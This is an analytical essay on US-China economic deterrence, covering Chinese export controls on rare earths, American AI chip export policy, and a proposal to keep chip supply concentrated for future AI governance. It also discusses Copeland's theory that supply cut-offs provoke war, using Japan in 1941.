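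In an invented example, Washington expects to gain 50 from cutting off chips to China. It would lose 80 from Chinese retaliation if it depends heavily on China, and 20 if it does not. Washington puts the chance of retaliation at 0.2 if China depends heavily on foreign supplies, and at 0.8 if China does not.

| American dependence on China | China's dependence on others | Expected loss from retaliation | What Washington does |
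|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.2 × 80 = 16 | Cuts off chips |
| High | Low | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | Holds back |
| Low | High | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Cuts off chips |
| Low | Low | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | Cuts off chips |

China deters the cut-off only when it has both halves of the strategy. The table somewhat understates the value of self-sufficiency, which also deters by denial. If China could make its own chips, Washington would gain less from an embargo, perhaps 10 instead of 50. An expected loss of 16 would then be enough to deter Washington.

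Self-sufficiency lets a country absorb the first blow in an economic conflict and still retaliate, much as a survivable second-strike force does in a nuclear one. Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) notes that China became a nuclear state in 1964 but had no credible, survivable second-strike force until the mid-2000s. Before then, an enemy might have hoped to destroy China's weapons before it could fire them. Unlike a nuclear force, however, an exporter still depends on its customers.

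### Five elements and no doctrine

Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis went looking for the strategy in Chinese policy for RAND Europe, a research institute. In *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* (2025) they report that China has no formal doctrine of economic deterrence. They do find a coherent system with five elements, spread across its security and economic policies:

- resilience in critical sectors, which subsidies and long-term contracts for raw materials help to provide
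- other countries' dependence on China
- a toolbox of retaliation that is ready to use
- a record of using it, so that others believe the threats
- a population prepared to absorb economic shocks.

Xi's speech covers resilience and dependence at length. The remaining elements mostly affect whether others expect China to act. A government that had never retaliated, or that feared its own public's reaction to shortages, would find it harder to make believable threats. Gong likewise sees China's willingness to accept losses in order to punish others as a calculated trade-off, made because punishment sends a credible signal.

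The lack of a doctrine makes deterrence harder, because a state can avoid provoking retaliation only if it knows what would provoke it. USCC describes China's export controls as deliberately opaque. Opacity lets Beijing deny that it is punishing anyone and adjust the pressure as relations change, but it also leaves other governments guessing which acts Beijing is trying to deter.

Ghiretti and colleagues nevertheless judge the system effective. CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It examines eight cases of Chinese economic coercion since 2010, including those against Japan, Norway, Australia and Lithuania, and finds that such coercion "simply is not very effective." The findings differ partly because CSIS's cases, like the crises that Pham and Scholten studied, leave out countries that kept quiet to avoid trouble.

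*How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself*, by the European think tank ECFR, describes such behaviour among European policymakers and companies, who avoid discussing a broad response to Chinese trade practices for fear that "the mere conversation will trigger escalation". ECFR also blames genuine disagreement among governments with different industries to protect, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence is due to deterrence.

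### A toolbox on the American model

China stopped rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, after ships collided near disputed islands, but never officially called this a ban. According to USCC, Beijing learned from the episode that it needed a legal system for such measures. Smugglers had evaded its controls, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against its rare earth export quotas. By 2016 the government had reduced more than a hundred rare earth producers to six, which were easier to supervise. In 2020 it passed the Export Control Law, which combined scattered rules into a system resembling the American one.

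China's basic tool is export licensing. A firm that wants to export a listed good applies to the authorities, who can ask who will use it and for what purpose, then approve, delay or refuse the sale. The applications also help officials map foreign supply chains and find out where else China has leverage. Licensing therefore gives Beijing both powers that Farrell and Newman describe, the power to watch trade and the power to stop it.

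China also keeps lists of foreign organisations, as the United States does with its Entity List. A company on China's unreliable entity list can lose its trade with China. A separate control list names organisations that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods from anyone, including sellers in third countries. In June 2026 the commerce ministry added 10 American and 20 Japanese entities to the control list, according to 冯 and 王 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons.

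The most ambitious power China has copied from the United States is control over goods made abroad, which the United States claims through its Foreign Direct Product Rule. China first used a similar power in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and applied the ban to products from third countries that contained them. Its rare earth rules of October 2025 went further, requiring licences for foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, though Beijing soon suspended several of that month's controls for a year.

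USCC warns against equating the two countries' powers here, because China has little experience enforcing such rules. South Korean manufacturers came under heavy pressure to comply after a warning from the Chinese commerce ministry, but USCC expects resistance from foreign companies that must choose between Chinese and American rules. China also has trouble with enforcement at home. In June 2026 the ministry offered rewards for reports of illegal mineral exports, including those routed through third countries, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

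A Brookings analysis of Chinese domestic debate describes a tension between China's public opposition to American sanctions and the desire to use trade dependence in the same way.

### Rules against leaving

In April 2026 China's cabinet issued regulations that allow retaliation against foreign governments and against companies that "interrupt normal transactions" with Chinese partners and so harm or threaten China's supply chain security. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun warns in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* that even moving a production line from China to South-East Asia might count. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) also lists "discriminatory de-risking" among the regulations' targets.

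The commerce ministry followed in June with rules for investigating such cases. 冯 and 王 explain that the ministry can stop a company from buying even ordinary goods that are on no control list, because the decision depends on the company's conduct. Investigations have no fixed time limit, and the ministry need not consult foreign governments first.

Dependence lasts only as long as customers cannot switch suppliers, and several of China's measures help to prevent them from switching. A ban on exporting rare earth processing technology, which Beijing widened in December 2023, slows the search for substitutes. USCC reports that Beijing has also told foreign companies not to stockpile rare earths or magnets if they want to keep receiving them. In China Observers' *Export Controls*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank, says one purpose of the controls is to prevent rival supply chains.

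A Chinese draft from October 2026 would ban or restrict the export of 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI, including designs for AI chips with stacked components, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Restricting these designs would give China leverage only if foreign firms need them, and the draft is not evidence that they do.

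### What the new five-year plan adds

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. The party's Central Committee had asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs "across the entire chain" in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and system software, according to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). The phrase "entire chain" suggests a correction to the factory-heavy subsidies that Khan described.

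The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) confirms that the final plan covers chip design software and production equipment as well as chips. It also describes plans for Chinese-controlled global supply chains and more legal tools for economic security. *China's 2026-2030 Five-Year Plan*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that planners expect research spending to grow by about 7 percent a year, about the same as in the previous five years. The plan is good evidence of Beijing's goals, but not of how close China is to making its own AI chips.

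### Customers who leave and customers China needs

Using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to reduce their dependence. After 2010 Japan spent 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes for rare earths. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from more than 90 percent to 60 percent, according to USCC, but the decline took about fifteen years. USCC adds that no other country made a comparable effort after 2010.

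Low prices also discourage customers from switching suppliers. The price of cobalt, a battery metal, fell from $40 to $15 a pound between 2022 and 2023 as Chinese producers competed for sales, and the only cobalt mine in the United States closed. An alternative supplier has to stay in business through years of low prices before a crisis makes it valuable.

China's need to sell abroad is harder to remove. A country that made everything it used could still depend on foreign buyers for jobs and income. Partly for this reason, Xi began his speech with a call to expand demand at home. Six years later, China's planners still describe the gap between strong supply and weak demand as "acute" in EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Congressional Research Service finds that Beijing's approach of raising supply in the hope of creating demand has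 made China more dependent on exports.

China's exports give it leverage over other countries but also make it depend on them. EUISS (2026), the European Union's security research institute, expects weak Chinese demand to send more cheap goods to Europe, making Europe more dependent and giving Beijing more leverage. But losing those sales would then hurt China more. *Collective Resilience*, a paper in the journal *International Security*, proposes exploiting this dependence by having countries that China has bullied promise to retaliate together against trade it relies on heavily. Beijing may lose little directly when it stops selling a few tonnes of a rare metal, but losing export markets for cars and machinery in return would hurt it much more.

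### Licences instead of an embargo

Defenders of China's approach can reply that China has not imposed a general embargo on rare earths. Licensing lets Beijing frighten customers without losing them. For example, *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that rare earth exports were 5.7 percent lower in May 2025 than a year earlier and 60.3 percent higher in June, after talks with Washington. Officials probably did not cause the whole swing, since exporters were still getting used to the new procedures. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, argues that case-by-case licensing lets China limit supply without declaring an embargo and shape how other countries adapt.

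An invented example shows why this could work. A carmaker would pay an extra 10 a year for magnets from outside China, and a complete cut-off would cost it 100. It will switch if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10 percent a year. Suppose it puts the chance at 20 percent, because it expects Washington to provoke Beijing sooner or later. Its expected loss is then 20 a year, so it switches. If Beijing would only delay licences, at a cost to the carmaker of 30, the expected loss is 6 and the carmaker keeps buying from China.

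Milder pressure also deters less. Delays too minor to drive the carmaker away may also be too minor to restrain Washington. Beijing can address this by keeping supplies flowing in normal times and reserving severe cuts for serious provocations, but customers must then believe that it will not cut them off for other reasons. Its controls on battery technology in July 2025, which USCC does not see as simply a response to any particular American policy, make that harder to believe. Even if Beijing were perfectly predictable, the carmaker could not control what Washington does, so it might still pay for another supplier.

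Governments may also leave a supplier that companies would keep. RSIS and Camba both explain the advantages of licensing, but they expect repeated restrictions to speed up the search for alternatives. Licensing can slow that search, but a government that sees dependence as a security risk may subsidise a new supplier even when Chinese magnets are cheaper and every licence arrives on time.

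## Two American views: withhold AI chips from China, or keep selling them

Using a chokepoint encourages customers to find another supplier, a problem the United States faces with AI chips and China faces with magnets. Some American politicians and analysts want to withhold the best chips anyway, so that China falls behind in AI. Others want to keep selling chips so that Chinese companies keep relying on American technology. The US government has moved back and forth between the two policies since 2022.

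### American chip controls since 2022

Most of the dispute concerns a few of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to comply with American export limits. The H200 is much more powerful but two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. Blackwell is the generation between them.

- In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to American chipmaking equipment. Officials said they wanted to deny China the chips behind its military modernisation and surveillance, according to Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*.
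- In January 2025 the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China. It allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
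- In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began reviewing H200 sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).
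- By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000) among the buyers. The Pentagon says all four have ties to the Chinese military.
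- In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China without saying why. In the same week, BIS began to require a licence for AI chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
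- On 3 December 2026 congressional leaders completed an agreement to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track exported chips, and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. They are not yet law.

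Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing, which was steering companies towards domestic chips, let in the first H200s only in August, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. In practice, American policy in 2026 was closer to withholding chips than the licences suggest.

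### The case for withholding

Supporters of withholding chips argue that compute decides who leads in AI. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas at once and serve more users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the November rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

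The controls have had some of this effect. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs, and that the United States has about five times as much training compute as China.

On this view, a lead in AI deters by denial. If American forces have better AI for finding targets, planning operations and attacking networks, Beijing should expect an attack on Taiwan to go worse. The benefit comes more from better software than from the chips inside weapons, which are often old. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest American stealth fighter uses 90-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago, while a new iPhone may use 3-nanometre ones. An army needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than a developer needs to train it. Withholding chips therefore has to stop China from training good models, because it can do little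 to stop Chinese forces from using them.

Supporters also doubt that the United States can save this chokepoint for a crisis. China is investing heavily in its own chips whatever Washington does, so a threat to cut it off will deter it less each year. Chips that American companies sell now could still be running when the crisis comes. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the three bills: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China".

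### Whose chokepoint lasts longer

Relying on chip controls makes more sense if they outlast China's control of rare earths. Camba asks whose leverage would have lasted longer if both countries had pushed their controls to the limit in 2025, and concludes that the United States has the advantage on five measures.

| Measure | Question | Rare earths, according to Camba | AI chips, according to Camba |
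|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | How long does the pressure last? | It is strongest at first, then high prices bring new mines and plants | Controls keep China from learning through access to the best technology |
| Replaceability | Can the target find a substitute? | Other countries have the ore and the know-how | China cannot replace the most advanced processors |
| Precision | Can the holder choose whom it hurts? | A ban also raises costs for Chinese manufacturers | Performance limits determine exactly which chips China can buy |
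| Feedback | Does use strengthen or weaken the holder? | Each use brings investment in rival suppliers | Chinese purchases help pay for better American chips |
| Sustainability | Can the holder keep it up? | Pollution and rising costs erode China's advantage | American companies and investors have deep pockets |

On how long such leverage lasts, Camba points to Japan, which sought new suppliers after 2010, and to Europe, which replaced most of its Russian energy imports in less than two years. Japan is the closer parallel, and its dependence took about fifteen years to decline. Camba expects new rare earth projects to weaken China's position significantly by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity. China's leverage could still deter a war before then.

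Camba argues that American telecoms companies taught Huawei and ZTE their trade by moving production to China, and that the chip controls prevent a repeat. Huawei has made progress anyway. According to analysts in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), its Ascend 950 series is by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. But the H200 is two generations old, so the controls may still be keeping China behind.

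Camba's argument that other countries can replace Chinese supply is strongest for light rare earths, which they can produce fairly quickly once they have investment and permits. Camba concedes that heavy rare earths, which magnets need to withstand heat, will take longer, partly because the markets for them are small. China's control is therefore strongest over the materials for which weapons makers can least accept a poor substitute. Some buyers can draw on stockpiles during a shortage. Hyundai and Kia, for example, hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars.

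China has found only partial substitutes for American chips. One is smuggling. Camba, citing the Center for a New American Security, puts it at around 140,000 chips in 2024, or 6 to 10 percent of China's AI compute. The other is domestic production. ABC News cites an estimate by Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, and a forecast that Nvidia's share will fall to 8 percent in 2026 while Huawei's rises to 50 percent.

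But market shares exaggerate how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's. Suppose Nvidia and Huawei each sell 40 chips and other companies sell 20. If Nvidia's sales fall to 8 and nobody else's change, Huawei's share rises from 40 to 59 percent without Huawei selling any more chips. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in mid-2026, so Huawei had not filled the gap Nvidia left.

Camba's argument about precision is weaker. It rests on a rise of about 40 percent in the Chinese price of an oxide used in magnets in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. An export ban normally leaves more of a good at home, which should make it cheaper there. Camba attributes the rise to speculation and hoarding, which may not last. The case-by-case licensing that Camba described in 2025 is also not inherently imprecise. The American limits were precise about chips, but they left a large gap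 by letting Chinese companies rent compute in other countries from chips they could not legally buy. BIS moved to close that gap only in November 2026.

Camba's argument about feedback treats the same process differently for each side. When Western governments respond to Chinese controls by funding new refineries, Camba takes it as a sign that China's leverage is fading. When Chinese companies respond to American controls by buying from Huawei, their purchases fund Huawei's next generation of chips, but Camba gives this little weight.

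Sustaining the controls takes political will as well as money. The American ban on the H20 lasted three months, and officials have disagreed about how strict to be. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS's announcement of its stricter November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Camba acknowledges that the controls depend on American leadership and on allies, but China does not catch up for good in any of the three futures Camba describes.

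Camba's measures also track how long pressure lasts, but a deterrent threat depends partly on how soon the harm begins. A government that expects a short war may worry more about running out of magnets within months than about slower growth in compute over several years. By this standard, the early impact of rare earth controls is an advantage, and Camba accepts that they led the United States to suspend a rule in 2025.

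### The case for selling

The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious commercial interest. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. He told the Associated Press in an interview that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that the United States should protect its security but also "compete and grow our technology industry and maximize our exports".

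Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the argument about dependence more bluntly, telling CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary because "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Bessent was defending the existing rules and did not claim that sales give Washington leverage.

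China's dependence on American chips comes largely from software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform, and a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of that work. While Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, they have less reason to improve the tools for Chinese chips. Camba agrees with this argument, and says that selling China weaker chips ties it to American hardware and software and lets Washington see who is buying. Camba therefore combines the two views, and would withhold the newest chips but sell older ones.

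The argument's weakness is that installed chips keep working after a cut-off, so each sale adds to the stock that China could fall back on. Fear of a cut-off also makes customers buy early. *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition*, a commentary by Rogier Creemers and Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Chinese companies rushed to buy high-end chips before controls took effect.

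Renting out compute is a better way to create dependence than selling chips. If a Chinese company trains its models in a Malaysian data centre that an American ally or company controls, the owner can end its access the same day. The November rule restricts such rentals. That makes sense if the aim is to deny China compute, but it gives up a threat that Washington could have carried out much faster than a ban on chip sales.

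The second argument for selling is that Chinese customers help pay for the next generation of American chips. This matters little for Nvidia at present. Its licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2.1 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next quarter without any such sales. Unrestricted access to China would be worth more, but Nvidia is not short of money for research. ASML would lose more from a ban, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal.

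The third argument, that a ban creates the rival industry, has better support. Chinese companies had long been reluctant to adopt domestic technology that was worse than imports, and RUSI argues that American controls pushed them to follow Beijing's plans. RUSI also credits the chip shortage with pushing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently.

Beijing's push for self-sufficiency began before the 2022 controls, however, and some of the growth would have happened without them. Beijing also continued to favour domestic chips after Washington reopened H200 sales, so the argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the original controls than as a reason to lift them now. Chinese companies that have seen Washington stop sales, resume them and tighten the rules again have good reason to keep a domestic supplier, even if American chips are better.

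### Harm now or harm later

The two camps mean different things by leverage. RUSI distinguishes between sanctions that deny a target some capability and sanctions that deter it from certain conduct. Supporters of withholding chips mean the harm that controls do now by preventing Chinese companies from training some models, while supporters of selling mean the harm that Washington could still threaten. The United States cannot use the same chip for both purposes, because it cannot threaten to stop sales that it has already stopped.

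Suppose Beijing expects to gain 60 from attacking Taiwan, but to lose 50 from an American chip cut-off and 20 from other punishments. If American companies are still selling chips, the expected loss is 70 and Beijing holds back. If Washington has already stopped sales, Beijing would expect to lose only the other 20. Withholding chips then deters the attack only if it has weakened China enough to reduce the expected gain by more than 40.

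China's own chip production weakens both policies. If Chinese companies could replace four fifths of what they buy from the United States, the threatened loss from a cut-off would fall from 50 to 10. The total would then be 30, and Beijing would attack even though Washington had kept selling. Withholding chips would also harm China less, because it would be short of fewer of them.

A chokepoint's declining value is therefore a reason to use it now only if the benefit outlasts the chokepoint. A lead in AI might last if better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so that a small advantage grows. But it might disappear within a year or two if Chinese developers can copy American methods cheaply. Much of the disagreement is about which outcome is more likely, and whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the years after them.

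Washington can combine the two policies by withholding some goods and threatening to withhold others. For example, the current bill on chipmaking machines would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the servicing. Chinese factories could keep running the machines as long as Washington allowed the servicing, and Washington could withdraw its permission in a crisis.

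### Preserving the option to restrain AI

Some researchers want to keep the chip supply chain concentrated because they worry that advanced AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and that governments may one day want to stop anyone from building it. This concern has little to do with deterring China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

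Barnett's plan for restraint would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. States would gather all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and would track the production of new chips to ensure they went only there. The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. Nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

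The plan is feasible only if inspectors can find the chips. Barnett therefore calls the current concentration of the supply chain a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. Barnett argues that governments should, at a minimum, allow exports of this equipment only to places that would probably accept inspections later.

Concentration alone would not be enough for long. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the high end, it would take about 1,700 after one year. Barnett therefore also wants limits on some AI research.

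This reasoning supports controls on chipmaking machines more clearly than a ban on selling chips. If a ban leads China to build its own complete supply chain, there will be more factories to monitor, and the United States and its allies will no longer be able to limit China's output by withholding equipment. Selling chips could slow that effort, but it would also spread hardware that inspectors might later struggle to find. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases and offering them remote access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. The November rule makes such access harder for Chinese companies to get.

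Barnett's plan would need China's agreement in any case, because it relies on the United States and China to accept inspections and bring in their allies. A separate Chinese supply chain would make inspections harder, but the two governments could still reach an agreement if both wanted one.

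## The view that cutting off supplies provokes war

Both American policies assume that China would tolerate losing American chips, whether now or in a crisis. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state facing such a loss may go to war instead. According to the trade expectations theory in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, dependence restrains a state only while it expects the supply to continue. Once it expects a cut-off, its dependence gives it a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

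### When dependence becomes a motive

*Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a roundtable on Copeland's book of the same name, discusses his numerical example. A state has an economy worth 100 without foreign trade, and trade raises it to 110. If its partner then stops trading, the economy falls to 85, below where it started, because its industries have come to rely on foreign supplies. Liberal theorists count the gain of 10 as the state's reason to keep the peace, while realists count the drop of 15 below the starting point as its vulnerability. Copeland adds the two, so the state's dependence is 25.

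To see when the state in the example would fight, suppose it could seize the supplies by force and that the war would leave its economy at 90.

| Chance of a cut-off, as the state sees it | Expected economy if it keeps the peace | Economy after a war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 90 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 87.5 | 90 | War |

The state does better by going to war if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 80 percent. A more dependent state, whose economy would fall to 60 in a cut-off, would go to war if it thought the chance was above 40 percent.

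The earlier inequality showed that the threat of a cut-off no longer restrains a target that expects one whatever it does. Copeland's theory adds that if war can win back the supplies, the target gains more by attacking the more it needs them.

Patrick Shea, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that the economy would not stay at 85, because its industries could adapt to doing without trade and it would eventually return to 100. Copeland replies that a great power cares about its position relative to others, so returning to 100 in five years helps little if its rivals have meanwhile grown to 120 or 130.

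Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and found support for it in 86.7 percent of them. Another reviewer, Benjamin Fordham, points out that every period in the sample was, or led up to, a crisis or war. The sample therefore leaves out countries that traded and stayed on good terms, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. It can show how fear of a cut-off contributes to war, but not how often states have that fear and keep the peace.

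### Japan and American oil

Copeland's most detailed case is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the war had made it more dependent on American oil. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The United States therefore supplied roughly 70 percent of the oil Japan used. Japan's stocks would last 18 to 24 months at the normal rate of use, and less if it fought another major campaign.

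Washington tightened its restrictions over about a year and a half:

- In January 1940 it ended its commercial treaty with Japan.
- In July 1940 President Roosevelt banned sales of high-octane aviation fuel and of some lubricants, steel and scrap iron. In September the ban grew to cover all scrap iron.
- In December 1940 and January 1941 the administration added iron ore, steel, copper and several other metals.
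- On 26 July 1941, as Japan moved to occupy southern Indochina, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese buyers now needed an export licence and also a permit to spend their own dollars.
- By August 1941 officials in the State and Treasury departments were refusing every application, so the oil stopped. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

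Japanese leaders then began to estimate how long their fuel would last. In September, Suzuki told the emperor in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November, Hideki Tojo, who had become prime minister in October, gave a later date: "Two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use." The estimates differ greatly, but by either one, Japan would grow weaker if it waited.

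The military balance was also getting worse for Japan. Record reports that in late 1941 Japan's navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage. The Japanese expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, as American shipyards delivered the ships Congress had ordered.

The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, were the only other convenient source of enough oil for Japan. Suzuki estimated that Japan could take the key points in South-East Asia within three or four months, obtain some oil after about six months and make full use of the region's resources after two years. If the six months ran from the start of the war, an attack in December 1941 would bring in the first oil at about the time Suzuki expected the reserves to run out, but waiting until spring would leave Japan without new oil for a time after that.

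Washington offered to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, but Japanese leaders saw withdrawal as giving up their empire. "Japan would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender without a struggle," said Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff. On 6 September the leadership resolved to prepare for war while continuing to negotiate. On 1 December it approved war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Tojo presented war as the only way out, according to the *Data commentary* of JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records. Record describes the attack on Pearl Harbor six days later as essentially a raid to protect the flank of the main campaign, the conquest of South-East Asia.

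### Whether the embargo caused the attack

On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, Japanese leaders adopted a policy of advancing south. They resolved that Japan would not hesitate to declare war on Britain and the United States. This suggests that Japan would have started the war even without the embargo, which affected only the timing.

*Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar account from the Japanese navy's point of view, disagrees. It calls the July policy "not a decision to wage war" and says its main aims were to occupy southern Indochina and speed up preparations. The defeated navy had reason to play down its earlier intentions, but Japan kept negotiating until late November, which would be odd if it had settled on war in July.

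According to the same account, Japanese leaders had put the chance that the United States would break off economic relations at fifty-fifty or less. Roosevelt hinted at an oil embargo on 24 July, three days after France had agreed to let Japanese troops move in. Like the French army in the Aosta Valley, Japan depended on American supplies but did not take the threat of losing them seriously enough before it acted. By August Japan had lost the oil, and the United States had no comparable threat left to make.

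Historians also dispute what Roosevelt intended. In Record's account, Roosevelt wanted a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could tighten now and then, and he expected a complete embargo to provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies. Dean Acheson, a State Department official who believed that no rational Japanese leader would attack the United States, helped turn the freeze into a complete embargo. Roosevelt learned of this after a trip to meet Churchill and did not reverse it. Lehmann (2009) instead finds that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from the years after the First World War.

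Copeland also thinks Roosevelt kept the embargo on purpose. In his view, Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was struggling to hold off Germany, and Roosevelt preferred to draw Japan south. Shea replies that, if so, Japan would have gone to war with or without the embargo. Copeland accepts this and says the theory explains why Japan fought the United States rather than the Soviet Union. This is a large concession, because it means restoring the oil would have changed Japan's enemy without keeping the peace.

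Record similarly considers war probably inevitable by the end of 1941 because of Japan's ambitions, even though the embargo "provoked rather than cowed Japan". Fordham adds that domestic politics, including assassinations, had helped produce leaders who would start a war many of them expected to lose. A different government might have accepted the American terms.

Japan's case is therefore good evidence that a complete cut-off can remove the last restraint on a government that already wants to expand, but much weaker evidence that a cut-off would drive an otherwise peaceful state to war.

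### The fear of blockade in the 1930s

The historian Nicholas Mulder argues more broadly in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that sanctions, which the League of Nations intended to prevent war, frightened Germany, Italy and Japan into seeking raw materials by conquest. Schneider interviews Mulder about the evidence in *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. In December 1935, weeks after the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia, German defence planners met to discuss how to withstand similar sanctions. The Four Year Plan followed in 1936, and aimed to make Germany independent in fuel within 18 months and ready for a war of conquest within four years.

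Mulder borrows the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from fellow historian Christopher Clark to describe a government's sense that its chances are getting worse and that it must fight soon or not at all. In Japan, the oil embargo set off the last stage of this sense. Mulder notes that American rearmament would have reduced exports to Japan somewhat even without severe restrictions, because the United States needed the materials itself.

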